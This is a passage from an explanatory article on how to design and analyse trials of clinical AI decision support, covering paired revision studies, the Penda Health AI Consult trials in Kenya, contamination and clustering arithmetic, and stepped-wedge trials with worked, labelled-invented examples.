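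The order in which the physician and the AI worked clearly changed what the AI contributed. In a sample of cases, the AI's own list contained all three diagnoses from a physician's draft 48% of the time when it had seen the draft and 3% of the time when it had not, even though its instructions told it to analyse the case independently first. An AI that mostly agrees with the draft has less to add as a second opinion. The AI scored 87% working alone, so physicians probably gained by relying on it. Having the AI go first could do more harm if it were worse than the physicians.

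The trial's figure for physicians without AI, 75%, comes from the drafts of the AI-second group. Those physicians had watched a demonstration of the AI at the start of the session, so they knew they would use it later. But Everett and colleagues can compare them with physicians in an earlier trial, who worked on the same cases without any AI and had a median score of 74%. This is the best available sign that anticipating AI does not change drafts much, although the two trials recruited different physicians and used different graders.

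In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 50 physicians to watch a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a white man or a Black woman. The physicians answered four questions. After each one, they saw GPT-4's advice or consulted it themselves, and could then change their answer. Average accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw the man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the woman. Because the AI advice always came after the physician's first answer, the trial did not test the effect of order.

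Physicians in this trial had already read GPT-4's advice on the first question when they gave their initial answer to the second, which was about the same patient. Only the first question was free of earlier advice, and just 12% of physicians initially got it right. The advice could have improved later "before" answers, which would make the measured gain too small. But physicians also got a second look at each question, and some might have corrected themselves without AI, which would make the gain too large.

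### The missing comparison

Researchers could randomly select some patients for whom health workers neither expect nor receive AI feedback. The record system would have to tell the health worker before the consultation, so that they don't write the draft expecting help. Comparing these plans with drafts written in expectation of AI would estimate the effect of anticipation, and comparing them with the revised plans would estimate the effect of using AI for some patients. For another random set, health workers could reread and revise their drafts without feedback, which would show how much of the gain comes from a second look.

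The closest existing example is an online experiment with 228 intensive-care physicians, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026). Each physician saw four to six cases and received AI advice on all but one, chosen at random. In 47.1% of cases without advice and 56.3% of cases where the AI recommended a single treatment, physicians chose a treatment that an expert panel rated best. That difference could be due to chance. The cases without advice fairly represent practice without AI only if physicians did not put less effort into them because they expected advice, and learned nothing useful from the other cases.

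This comparison is between different patients, so it loses the precision of pairing. If carelessness raised the error rate of drafts from 60% to 66%, as in the invented example, researchers would need about 1,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. They might detect a loss of effort with fewer patients by measuring the minutes spent on the draft or the number of questions asked of the patient. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports a check of this kind from an experiment on whether people follow AI less when they worry about how it looks. The worry had no significant effect on the accuracy or speed of the answers they gave before seeing the AI's recommendation. But extra effort helped little on this task, and participants in both groups expected AI.

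Including patients without feedback would not show what health workers had learned, because the same workers would write those patients' plans. In the second row of the invented table, the error rate for these patients would be about 52%, not 60%. As in colonoscopy, measuring the effect of this learning requires a group that never uses the AI.

### Counting harmful revisions

Pairing lets researchers count the good plans that AI advice made worse, which is its great advantage for safety. In Kano, the on-site physicians' ratings of healthy time lost were better for the revised plan in about 18% of cases. Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025) put the share made worse at 14% in slides on the study. A trial with separate groups would have found only a small average improvement and missed the harmful revisions. In the AI-second group of Everett and colleagues, scores for diagnosis and next steps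 rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, found that specialists corrected 35% to 47% of their wrong diagnoses after seeing conflicting AI advice, but sometimes adopted wrong advice.

Some of the harmful revisions in Kano may be noise in the ratings. The on-site physicians and the outside reviewers agreed only a little more often than chance on which plan would lose the patient less healthy time (kappa of 0.16 to 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But others are easy to identify as harmful. For one patient who did have malaria, the AI advised making sure the test was positive before treating. The health worker instead removed the test from the plan and kept the drug.

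Pairing also lets researchers check how well people filter advice. Abaluck and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5, classify the AI's recommendations, which averaged 3.8 per patient. By their counts, health workers followed 37% of the recommendations that would have brought the plan closer to the physician's and 34% of those that would have moved it further away. The health workers' filtering therefore gave these patients little protection from bad advice.

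The count can miss harm that occurs before the comparison. If users write a worse draft because they expect AI advice, and the advice then repairs only half the damage, the revision counts as an improvement even though the patient would have been better off without the AI.

This design also measures harm by judgement, because no patient follows both plans. In Kano, patients received neither plan, and physicians had to judge what would have happened under each. The AI saved an estimated 147 hours of healthy time per patient, with a standard error of 353. The range runs from about 35 days saved to 23 days lost, so the study can't rule out serious average harm. In an ordinary clinic, patients would receive the revised plan, and researchers could observe its outcome but not the outcome the draft would have had. To compare the outcomes, they would have to randomize which plan each patient receives,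 at least where a physician considers both acceptable.

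## Kenyan clinics that assigned AI by clinician

Two studies at Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, compared clinicians who had an AI tool for all of their patients with clinicians who had it for none. Clinicians without the tool wrote their notes expecting no help from it, and those with it had no unaided cases to carry its advice into. This is a better comparison than the Kano study's, which could not show how health workers would plan treatment if they expected no AI advice.

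Both studies assigned patients in clusters, so all of a clinician's patients were in the same condition. This design needs more patients than randomizing each patient separately, and clinicians can still tell colleagues in the comparison group what they learned from the AI.

### What the tool does

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a supervised year of practice, and usually has no senior doctor to consult. Each time the officer finishes a field in the electronic record, such as the patient's history, the diagnosis or the medicines, a tool called AI Consult sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o and shows the result as a colour. Green means no concerns. Yellow comes with a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red comes with a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before going on, but they don't have to change the plan.

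NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how an AI alert helped Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer who thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. The yellow alert flagged his raised heart rate and included an instruction to check his heart. She heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. After such a case, a clinician may well listen more carefully to the next feverish infant's heart, whether or not an alert appears.

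### The 2025 rollout

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits to 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI. During the first month, an induction period, Penda adjusted the alerts and fixed a fault that made them slow. From 1 March, it also coached the clinicians who had the tool, appointed enthusiastic colleagues as champions, and told each clinician how their response to red alerts compared with their peers'. The error rates in the table are calculated from the error reductions in the paper and the number of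 visits it took to avoid one error.

| Type of error | Reduction in induction month | Reduction from 1 March | Approximate error rates from 1 March, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% | 28% and 19% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% | 35% and 31% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% | 35% and 29% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% | 57% and 49% |

The later gains in diagnosis and treatment reflect the combined effect of the AI and the coaching, because the comparison clinicians got neither. A clinic that installed the tool without coaching its staff might see results closer to those in the first column.

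The physicians judged visits from the notes, and often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error (kappa of 0.22 to 0.29). Clinicians with AI also wrote longer notes, which may have made their care look better than it was. Penda's follow-up calls reached fewer than 40% of patients. Of the patients reached, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the comparison group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

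### Clinicians who learned to avoid the alerts

Penda also ran the AI silently for the comparison clinicians and logged the colours they would have seen, which allows a comparison of how the two groups worked before any advice appeared. In the AI group, the share of visits that drew a red alert the first time the AI checked some part of the notes fell from 45% at the start of the rollout to 35% by the end. In the comparison group, it stayed between 45% and 50%.

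The first colour on a field reflects what the clinician wrote before getting advice on it. Advice on the history could still improve the diagnosis a few minutes later, but Korom and colleagues found the same decline in alerts about the history alone. A change in patients or alert settings is also an unlikely explanation, because the comparison group's rate stayed steady. The clinicians had apparently learned what would trigger an alert and dealt with it in advance.

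If Penda had switched the tool on and off patient by patient, as Dane County did with its risk score, the same clinicians would have applied what they learned from it to their patients without AI. By the end of the rollout, about 20% of visits with AI finished with a red alert unresolved, compared with 40% without AI. Clinicians in the comparison group fixed some problems on their own, so roughly five visits finished red for every six that started red. If AI-trained clinicians had started 35% of their unaided visits in red and fixed problems at the same rate, about 30% of those visits would have finished red. By this rough estimate, the trial would have found a gap of 10 points instead of 20.

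This estimate assumes that clinicians who had AI for only half of their patients would have learned just as much and kept their new habits when the AI was off. It also concerns alerts, which only partly measure the quality of care. The physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red treatment alert and 34% of those that ended with a green one, but alert colour gave no information about the choice of tests. Some of what clinicians learned may have been how to write notes that the AI accepts.

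Colleagues seem to have passed on little of this learning, since the comparison group's alert rate did not fall, but they may have passed on some. One clinician told Penda that better notes "had a ripple effect on non users of AI", and the typical note in the comparison group grew from about 400 characters to 490, almost as large an increase as in the AI group (500 to 600). Penda's leaders also used training sessions to discuss real cases in which a clinician had acted on a red alert, so any comparison clinicians who attended learned from those cases without having the tool.

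### The 2026 trial

On 22 April 2025, four days after the rollout ended, a larger team (Agweyu and colleagues) began a formal trial of AI Consult in all 16 Penda clinics. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the tool and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients by mid-July. Research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, and physicians then decided whether the treatment had failed. Neither the research assistants nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis.

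Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the comparison group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinicians and between clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). This corresponds to about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients (range 13 fewer to 1 more).

The notes improved more clearly. In a review of 2,000 visits, physicians were more likely to rate the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74), the treatment plan (1.71) and the completeness of the notes (1.68) higher when the clinician had AI. Clinicians could copy parts of the AI's suggestions into the record, so these ratings partly measure the AI's writing. In Kano, too, reviewers working from notes saw a larger benefit than the physicians who had examined the patients. Agweyu and colleagues found no difference in how often clinicians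 prescribed antibiotics or malaria drugs correctly, or in how they managed high blood pressure.

The trial was too small to confirm a benefit of the size it estimated. The researchers had sized it expecting AI to halve failures, from 2% to 1%. Detecting a 23% reduction in the odds of failure with the usual 80% chance would have taken about 40,000 patients. The researchers decided against extending the trial because reliable results on hospitalizations and deaths would have needed over 100,000 patients.

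Treatment failure is also an awkward measure of an AI that discourages unnecessary drugs, because a patient who leaves without an antibiotic they expected may return sooner, and a return visit can count as a failure. In the rollout, 7.9% of patients whose medicines the physicians considered inappropriate sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those whose medicines they considered appropriate.

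### Why the crude and adjusted results disagree

The simple percentages suggest that AI slightly increased treatment failures, while the adjusted odds ratio suggests that it reduced them. This can happen when the two groups are spread unevenly across clinics whose patients differ. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the comparison group, while the Pipeline clinic contributed 90 and 585. If treatment failed more often at Zimmerman for reasons unrelated to AI, the AI group would look worse overall. The table uses the real patient numbers with invented failure rates that are a quarter lower with AI at both clinics.

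| Clinic | Patients with AI | Patients without AI | Failures with AI (invented) | Failures without AI (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 1,088 | 401 | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Pipeline | 90 | 585 | 0.75% | 1.0% |
| Both together | 1,178 | 986 | 2.8% | 2.2% |

The adjusted analysis mostly avoids this problem by comparing clinicians who work in the same clinic. It also accounts for differences between individual clinicians. If two or three busy clinicians in the AI group had many failures for reasons unrelated to the AI, all of those failures would count against the AI in the crude percentages, but only some would in the adjusted analysis.

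The adjusted result is therefore the better guide, but it is worrying that the choice of analysis moves the odds ratio from 1.08 to 0.77. Agweyu and colleagues report that estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI, but this is weaker support than it sounds, because their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average and most clinics had only a few failures.

Trials that assign few clusters often end up unbalanced. Hemming and Taljaard (2023), in *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*, recommend considering restricted randomization, which rules out badly unbalanced assignments in advance. Penda had restricted its randomization in the rollout by splitting the clinicians within each clinic. Even so, one of Penda's three regions accounted for 43% of AI visits and 34% of comparison visits, partly because some clinicians see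 more patients than others.

### What clustering costs

Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, because the clinician may be unusually careful or may work in a clinic with sicker patients. A clinician's hundredth patient therefore adds less information than another clinician's first. The intracluster correlation, ρ, measures this similarity as the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clinicians rather than among each clinician's patients.

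Suppose each patient's outcome has variance σ², and any two patients of the same clinician have correlation ρ. The sum of m outcomes then has m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the clinician's average:

(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the patients were unrelated, the variance would be σ²/m. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which tells researchers how many times more patients they need because of clustering. Agweyu and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per clinician, which implies

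ρ = (1.5 − 1)/(90 − 1) ≈ 0.0056

About half a percent of the variation would then lie between clinicians. Clinicians could still differ substantially, because most of the variation in a rare yes-or-no outcome is chance. With an average failure rate of 2%, a ρ of 0.0056 means that clinicians' true failure rates have a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point, so some would have a rate of 1% and others 3%.

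The design effect grows quickly with cluster size. If the trial had assigned whole clinics, each of the 16 would have had about 560 patients, and the same ρ would have given a design effect of 4.2. However many patients a clinic enrolled, it could not provide more information than 1/ρ unrelated patients, here about 178, so 16 clinics could never provide more than the equivalent of about 2,850. The planned trial had the equivalent of 6,000 (9,000 divided by its design effect of 1.5). The ρ for clinics may differ from the ρ for clinicians, but it would have to be less than half as large for 16 clinics to match the planned trial with any number of patients.

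### When contamination costs more than clustering

Contamination also increases the number of patients a trial needs. If a share c of the AI's effect reaches the comparison group, the difference between the groups shrinks to 1 − c of its true size. The sample required is proportional to one over the square of the difference, so it grows by a factor of 1/(1 − c)². Hemming, Taljaard and colleagues (2021), in *Contamination*, compare this with the design effect. Clustering requires fewer patients when

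1/(1 − c)² > 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which means c > 1 − 1/√(design effect)

With a design effect of 1.5, the threshold is about 18%.

| Share of the effect that leaks | Sample needed if each patient is randomized | Sample needed if clinicians are randomized (design effect 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 1.23 | 1.5 |
| 18% | 1.49 | 1.5 |
| 30% | 2.04 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 4.00 | 1.5 |

A c of 18% can mean that 18% of comparison patients get the full benefit, or that all of them get 18% of it. The formula assumes a continuous outcome. For a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, the threshold is closer to 21%, because contamination also makes failures rarer in the comparison group, which reduces random variation there. If the rough estimate from the red alerts is right and about half the effect would have leaked into the comparison group, randomizing patients at Penda would have required nearly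 three times as many patients as randomizing clinicians.

An older rule, from Torgerson (2001), puts the threshold at 30% contamination. Torgerson calculated in *Contamination in trials* that a trial needs about twice as many participants at that level. The rule is therefore correct for a design effect of about 2, but researchers have also used it for trials with other design effects. Nagle, Lewis and colleagues (2006), in *Evaluation of a decision aid for prenatal testing of fetal abnormalities*, cited the 30% figure to justify assigning general practitioners, although their design effect was 1.25. By the formula, clustering would have saved them participants once contamination passed about 11%.

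Torgerson mainly argued that researchers assign clusters too readily. He cites a trial of stop-smoking counselling that needed 2,000 participants because it assigned clusters. Individual assignment would have needed only 1,282 if there were no contamination, and with 2,000 participants it could have tolerated up to 20% contamination. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* (Magill, Knight and colleagues, 2019) found that about one in eight comparison participants in mental health trials typically received the treatment under test. That is below the 18% threshold, although an AI that teaches its users something with every case may cause more contamination than a course of therapy.

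Clustering can also bias which patients enrol, because the doctor or clinic often already has its assignment when they join. In most drug trials, patients agree to take part before anyone knows which treatment they will get. In the smoking trial, the comparison practices recruited nearly twice as many people as the counselling practices, and the patients they recruited were at higher risk of heart disease. Hemming and Taljaard consider this bias worse than contamination, because nobody can predict in which direction it will shift the result.

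Penda's trial was open to this bias because patients agreed to take part after the clinicians had been assigned. However, the two groups were nearly equal in size and very similar in age, sex and diagnosis, and the patients did not know which group they were in. Follow-up is a possible weakness, since the researchers lost contact with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the comparison group. Those numbers are small compared with the whole trial but not with the failures, of which there were about 100 in each group.

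### Why more patients don't remove the bias

These comparisons show only which design needs fewer patients to detect an effect, not whether the estimated effect is the right size. Suppose AI cuts failures from 2% to 1%, but 30% of the benefit leaks to the comparison group. The trial will find a fall from 1.7% to 1%, and enrolling more patients would make that estimate more precise without correcting it. *Heterogeneity in pragmatic randomised trials* makes the same objection to treating contamination as a sample size problem, and adds that contamination affecting only one group can exaggerate an effect as well as shrink it.

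Hemming and colleagues accept that the diluted estimate is too small and suggest reading it as a lower bound on the benefit. That reading is valid only if contamination can't make the comparison group perform worse, which it could if clinicians lose skill by using AI, as may have happened in the Polish colonoscopy clinics.

Keogh-Brown, Bachmann and colleagues (2007), in *Contamination in trials of educational interventions*, simulated several ways in which lessons could spread and found that cluster trials could be as biased as individually randomized ones, or more so. Clustering by clinician, for example, doesn't stop advice from spreading between colleagues who share a clinic.

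### Leaks that remained in the Kenyan trial

Agweyu and colleagues recorded some of the ways the AI could have reached comparison patients. More than one clinician took part in 306 visits, about 3% of the total, usually because of shift changes or follow-up reviews. The error in the record system that gave some comparison clinicians access to the tool affected 45 visits, about 1% of the comparison group. The researchers removed 254 visits from the main analysis because they could not be sure which trial condition the patient had received. Together, these visits are well below the 18% threshold.

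AI advice may also have reached comparison clinicians in ways the researchers could not count, and these may matter more than those they counted. Clinicians in the two groups worked in separate consultation rooms but shared clinics, so they could discuss cases between patients. Comparison clinicians could also use their ordinary sources of information, which may have included a general chatbot on a phone that the login controls on AI Consult could not block.

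The rollout may also have contaminated the comparison group. Penda has a little over 100 clinical officers, so many of those in the rollout must also have joined the trial that started four days later. If all 57 who had used AI joined and were split evenly between the groups, 28 or 29 of the 51 comparison clinicians had just spent up to eleven weeks with the tool. Clinicians who used it had learned to avoid red alerts, and some of that learning probably lasted. An earlier version of AI Consult, which clinicians had to request, had also been available since February 2024 and reached about 60% of visits. The comparison group therefore shows how clinicians work after losing an AI assistant, much as METR's later trial did for developers. The effect on clinicians who had never used an AI assistant could be larger.

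Penda could use the silent version of the tool to test whether comparison clinicians who had used AI in the rollout were still applying what they had learned. If so, they should draw fewer red alerts than comparison clinicians who had not used it. Penda could also test whether colleagues pass on AI advice, because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, 93% of trial patients saw a clinician with AI, compared with 13% at Pipeline. If colleagues pass on what they learn, comparison clinicians should draw fewer red alerts at clinics where more of their colleagues use AI. But clinics differ in other ways, so the evidence would be much stronger if researchers had randomly chosen the share of AI users in each one, as a two-stage design does.

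### Assigning whole practices

Assigning every clinician in a clinic to the same condition would stop most exchanges between colleagues, but a British trial shows that this can have drawbacks. *Improving Musculoskeletal Care Quality With a Web-Based Clinical Decision Support System* (Hill, Birkinshaw and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that guides doctors through the treatment of joint, muscle and back pain using fixed pathways rather than a language model. Every clinician in a practice that installed the tool could open it, so the researchers assigned whole practices, ten with the tool and nine without.

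The 19 practices had 10,182 eligible patients, an average of 536 each. Hill and colleagues assumed an intracluster correlation of 0.01, which at that size gives a design effect of 6.4. Under that assumption, the trial could compare the two groups about as precisely as one that randomized 1,600 patients individually. The groups were also uneven, with 4,268 patients in practices with the tool and 5,914 in the others.

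Low use was a bigger problem, since clinicians opened the tool for only 365 of the 4,268 patients (8.6%). If the tool helps only when clinicians open it, the average effect across all patients is 8.6% of the effect on those 365. By the same arithmetic as for contamination, the trial then needs about 135 times as many patients as it would if clinicians always opened the tool. AI Consult avoids this problem because it checks the notes automatically.

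Hill and colleagues therefore based their main result on visits where clinicians had used the tool. Reviewers found poor management in 2 of 60 patients in that group and 15 of 60 in the comparison group. The difference is large, but clinicians chose when to open the tool, so the comparison was no longer randomized. In the tool group, reviewers counted poor management only at visits where a clinician had used the tool, while in the comparison group they counted it anywhere in a three-month record. Assigning whole practices kept the tool out of the comparison group, but the main result doesn't rely on that assignment.

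Hemming and Taljaard advise randomizing the smallest unit that keeps contamination acceptable, because adding clusters improves precision more than enlarging them. Nagle and colleagues found a useful compromise by assigning 50 individual general practitioners, each from a different practice, so that no participant had a colleague in the other group. Penda, with 16 clinics, could not have done this alone, but a health ministry or a large insurer could.

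### What the Kenyan studies found about safety

The trial recorded 33 serious adverse events (27 hospitalizations and 6 deaths). Independent reviewers attributed none of them to the AI. In a later analysis, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the comparison group were hospitalized or died. The odds ratio was 0.77, but its confidence interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the data are compatible with AI nearly doubling the odds of these events.

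Reviewing events one by one can also miss harm that comes from relying on AI. If a clinician examines a patient less thoroughly because they expect the tool to catch mistakes, the record of a bad outcome may contain no wrong advice. Comparing clinicians who have the tool with those who don't could detect this harm, but only if the trial were large enough.

Agweyu and colleagues also had physicians check 1,000 of the AI's outputs behind red alerts. The physicians judged 918 safe and appropriate or mostly so, 40 neutral, 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 11 unsafe and inappropriate, so 4.2% were unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year. If 35% of them drew a red alert, as at the end of the rollout, and each had one alert of the same quality, about 5,900 visits a year would include such advice.

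Clinicians fully followed the AI's advice in 19.5% of the reviewed cases and partly followed it in 57.3%. But the physicians who reviewed the cases judged that the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice was justified in only 28.4% of them. Since most of the advice was good, clinicians were probably ignoring useful warnings more often than they were rejecting bad ones.

Checking red alerts cannot reveal dangers that the AI failed to flag. Penda staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the rollout, seven in the AI group and five in the comparison group. In three of the AI group's cases, the tool failed to suggest a safer alternative, including for a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm. One patient in each group died after the AI produced red alerts that might have prevented the death if someone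 had acted on them. The software logged the comparison patient's alerts without showing them to anyone, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw the AI group patient's alerts, because the display was still unreliable.

The trial's abstract and a University of Birmingham press release, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, both describe AI assistance as safe. In the paper's discussion, however, Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms, that they had set no non-inferiority margin in advance, and that readers should not take the lack of a difference between the groups as evidence that care with AI is equally safe. Any contamination is a further reason for caution, because it can hide harm as well as benefit.

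## Stepped-wedge trials, in which every group gets the AI in random order

In the Kenyan trial, half of the clinicians worked without the AI tool until the trial ended. Many hospitals won't accept that for a tool they have already bought, but they usually introduce a tool in stages, training one department and fixing problems before moving on to the next. A stepped-wedge trial randomizes the order of this rollout. Every cluster, which might be a ward, a clinic or a single clinician, starts without the AI and ends with it.

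| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward A | no AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Ward B | no AI | no AI | AI | AI |
| Ward C | no AI | no AI | no AI | AI |

Researchers measure outcomes in every ward in every period. In periods 2 and 3, they can compare wards that have the AI with wards still waiting for it. They can also compare each ward's outcomes with its own earlier ones.

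Researchers usually choose this design for practical reasons. Afshar, Resnik and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*, explain that the University of Wisconsin's health system could not give its new tool to all clinicians at once but wanted to guarantee that they would all get it. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, the plan for a Brazilian trial in which whole cities switch to AI, adds that clinics accept a trial more readily when everyone eventually gets the tool. But giving everyone the tool is an advantage only if the tool is good, which the trial is meant to test.

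The design also protects the comparison periods from deskilling, which may have lowered unaided detection in the Polish colonoscopy centres. Clusters switch only from working without the AI to working with it, so every comparison period comes before the clinician's first use of the tool.

### How the analysis separates the AI from the calendar

Cases with AI come later, on average, than cases without it. If a flu season ends or a hospital hires more nurses during the trial, a simple comparison credits the AI with the improvement. The standard remedy is a model that the statisticians Hussey and Hughes published in 2007:

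Yijk = μ + βj + θ·Xij + αi + eijk

Yijk is the outcome of patient k in cluster i during period j, and μ is the overall starting level. The period effect βj covers everything that changes for all clusters at once. Xij is 1 if the cluster has the AI in that period and 0 if not, so θ is the effect of the AI. The cluster effect αi covers lasting differences between clusters, and eijk is the remaining variation.

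With two clinics and three periods, it is possible to follow the calculation by hand. Clinic A gets the AI in period 2 and clinic B in period 3. Subtract B's average outcome from A's in each period and call the gaps G1, G2 and G3. The period effects cancel, because both clinics share them. In period 1 neither clinic has the AI and in period 3 both do, so the model takes G1 and G3 as two measurements of the lasting difference between the clinics. Only G2 also contains the effect of the AI. If the analysis estimates a separate level for each clinic, the estimate is therefore

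θ = G2 − (G1 + G3)/2

Adjusting for time makes the estimate of the AI's effect less precise. In a trial with five steps, the date alone explains nearly half of the variation in who has the AI. If clusters hardly differ from one another, such a trial needs about 1.9 times as many patients as one that gives the AI to a random half of the clusters throughout. If clusters differ a lot, comparing each cluster with its own past can more than make up for the lost precision.

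### An algorithm that prompts nurses to call an interpreter

Hospital patients who prefer a language other than English often go without a professional interpreter. At the Mayo Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota, only about 15% of them saw one in person. *Improving In-person Interpreter Utilization in Complex Care* (Barwise, Strechen and colleagues, 2026) tested an algorithm that ranked these patients by how complex their care was. Each weekday morning, the study team sent the ranked list to the hospital's language service, which messaged the patients' nurses with the number to call for an interpreter.

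The trial ran from May 2023 to June 2024 in 35 hospital units, with seven more units due to start using the algorithm every 60 days. It enrolled 749 admissions without the algorithm and 672 with it. Patients in the two conditions waited about equally long for their first interpreter, with a hazard ratio of 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.29). A ratio above 1 means that patients with the algorithm got an interpreter sooner. Barwise and colleagues describe the odds ratio for the main outcome, whether the patient saw an in-person interpreter at all, as close to 1, and conclude that the findings support a larger trial.

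A larger trial would be more informative. The investigators had planned for 6,000 to 8,400 admissions, which would have given them a better than 80% chance of detecting a rise from 15% to 21%. With 1,421 admissions, the chance was only slightly above 50%, by a rough calculation that ignores differences between units. The result does rule out a very large improvement in waiting times. The messages may also have targeted the wrong obstacle, since a reminder doesn't help when no interpreter is free.

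### An AI that writes clinicians' notes

The Wisconsin tool, made by Abridge, is an ambient AI scribe. It records the conversation between clinician and patient on a phone, and a language model drafts the visit note for the clinician to check. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a 24-week trial in which 66 outpatient clinicians were individually randomized to three waves. The waves got access in weeks 1, 7 and 13 (Rethinking Clinical Trials, *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026*, 2026). The two main outcomes came from a questionnaire on burnout and professional fulfilment that the health system already used.

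| Outcome | Change with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Burnout score (1 to 5, higher is worse) | −0.44 | −0.62 to −0.25 |
| Professional fulfilment (1 to 5) | +0.14 | 0.004 to 0.28 |
| Hours a day spent on notes | −0.36 | −0.55 to −0.17 |
| Hours a day spent on notes, without the top 0.5% of observations | −0.34 | −0.43 to −0.25 |
| Hours a day of work outside working time, without the top 3% of observations | −0.19 | −0.38 to 0.00 |

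*Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers* (Xi, 2026) reports the published results in the first three rows, and the other two rows come from Afshar and Baumann's slides. The gain in fulfilment has a p-value of 0.04 but is not significant, because the investigators split the usual 5% error rate between two main outcomes and so required 0.025 for each. The saving in work outside working time fell from half an hour a day to about 11 minutes after the investigators removed extreme values that they considered artefacts of how they had processed the computer logs.

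Surveying the same clinicians repeatedly made a small trial workable. A trial that surveyed each clinician once would have needed about 220 clinicians for the same chance of detecting the effect the investigators were looking for. Comparing clinicians with themselves also protected the result from chance differences between the waves. Clinicians in the last wave started with a burnout score of 2.74, compared with 2.36 and 2.33 in the other two. That gap is nearly as large as the measured effect, so comparing the waves at a single point in time could have given a badly wrong estimate.

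The burnout result still comes from volunteers who wanted the tool and knew whether they had it. Some of the relief may have come from finally getting it. A pure novelty effect should fade, though, and Afshar and Baumann found no sign that the effects changed over the trial. Another trial of AI scribes, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), used parallel groups and needed 238 physicians to test two products.

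### When a growing harm looks like a benefit

The Hussey and Hughes model has one θ, so it assumes that the AI has its full effect at once and that the effect never changes. The Kenyan clinicians gradually learned to avoid red alerts, which is a reason to doubt this assumption for AI. If the assumption is false, the model's estimate can be badly wrong.

Suppose the same two clinics each make 20 errors per hundred patients without AI. The AI causes 2 extra errors per hundred in a clinic's first period of use and 8 in its second, perhaps because clinicians check its advice less over time. Nothing else changes the error rate.

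| Errors per hundred patients (invented) | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A (AI from period 2) | 20 | 22 | 28 |
| Clinic B (AI from period 3) | 20 | 20 | 22 |
| Gap, A minus B | 0 | 2 | 6 |

The estimate is 2 − (0 + 6)/2 = −1, which means the AI appears to prevent one error per hundred patients, even though it always causes errors and causes more of them over time.

The mistake arises in period 3, when both clinics have the AI. The model assumes that the AI affects them equally, so it attributes the gap between them to A being a worse clinic. Averaging the gaps of 0 and 6 gives an estimate that A makes 3 more errors than B regardless of the AI. The gap in period 2 is only 2, so the AI appears to have helped.

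In symbols, let δ1 be the effect in a clinic's first period with the AI and δ2 the effect in its second. Then G2 contains δ1, G3 contains δ2 − δ1, and the estimate is

θ = δ1 − (δ2 − δ1)/2 = 1.5·δ1 − 0.5·δ2

An AI that prevents 2 errors at first and 8 once people have learned to use it appears in the trial to cause 1 error. If the benefit instead fades from 8 errors prevented to 2, as it might when clinicians tire of alerts, the estimate is 11 errors prevented, more than the AI ever achieved.

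Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021) worked out the general case in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*. The estimate is a weighted sum of the effects at each length of use. The weights add up to 1, but the weight on the longest use is negative whenever the analysis allows for differences between clusters. For the three wards in the first grid, their formula gives weights of 1.2, 0.1 and −0.3 if the analysis estimates a separate level for each ward.

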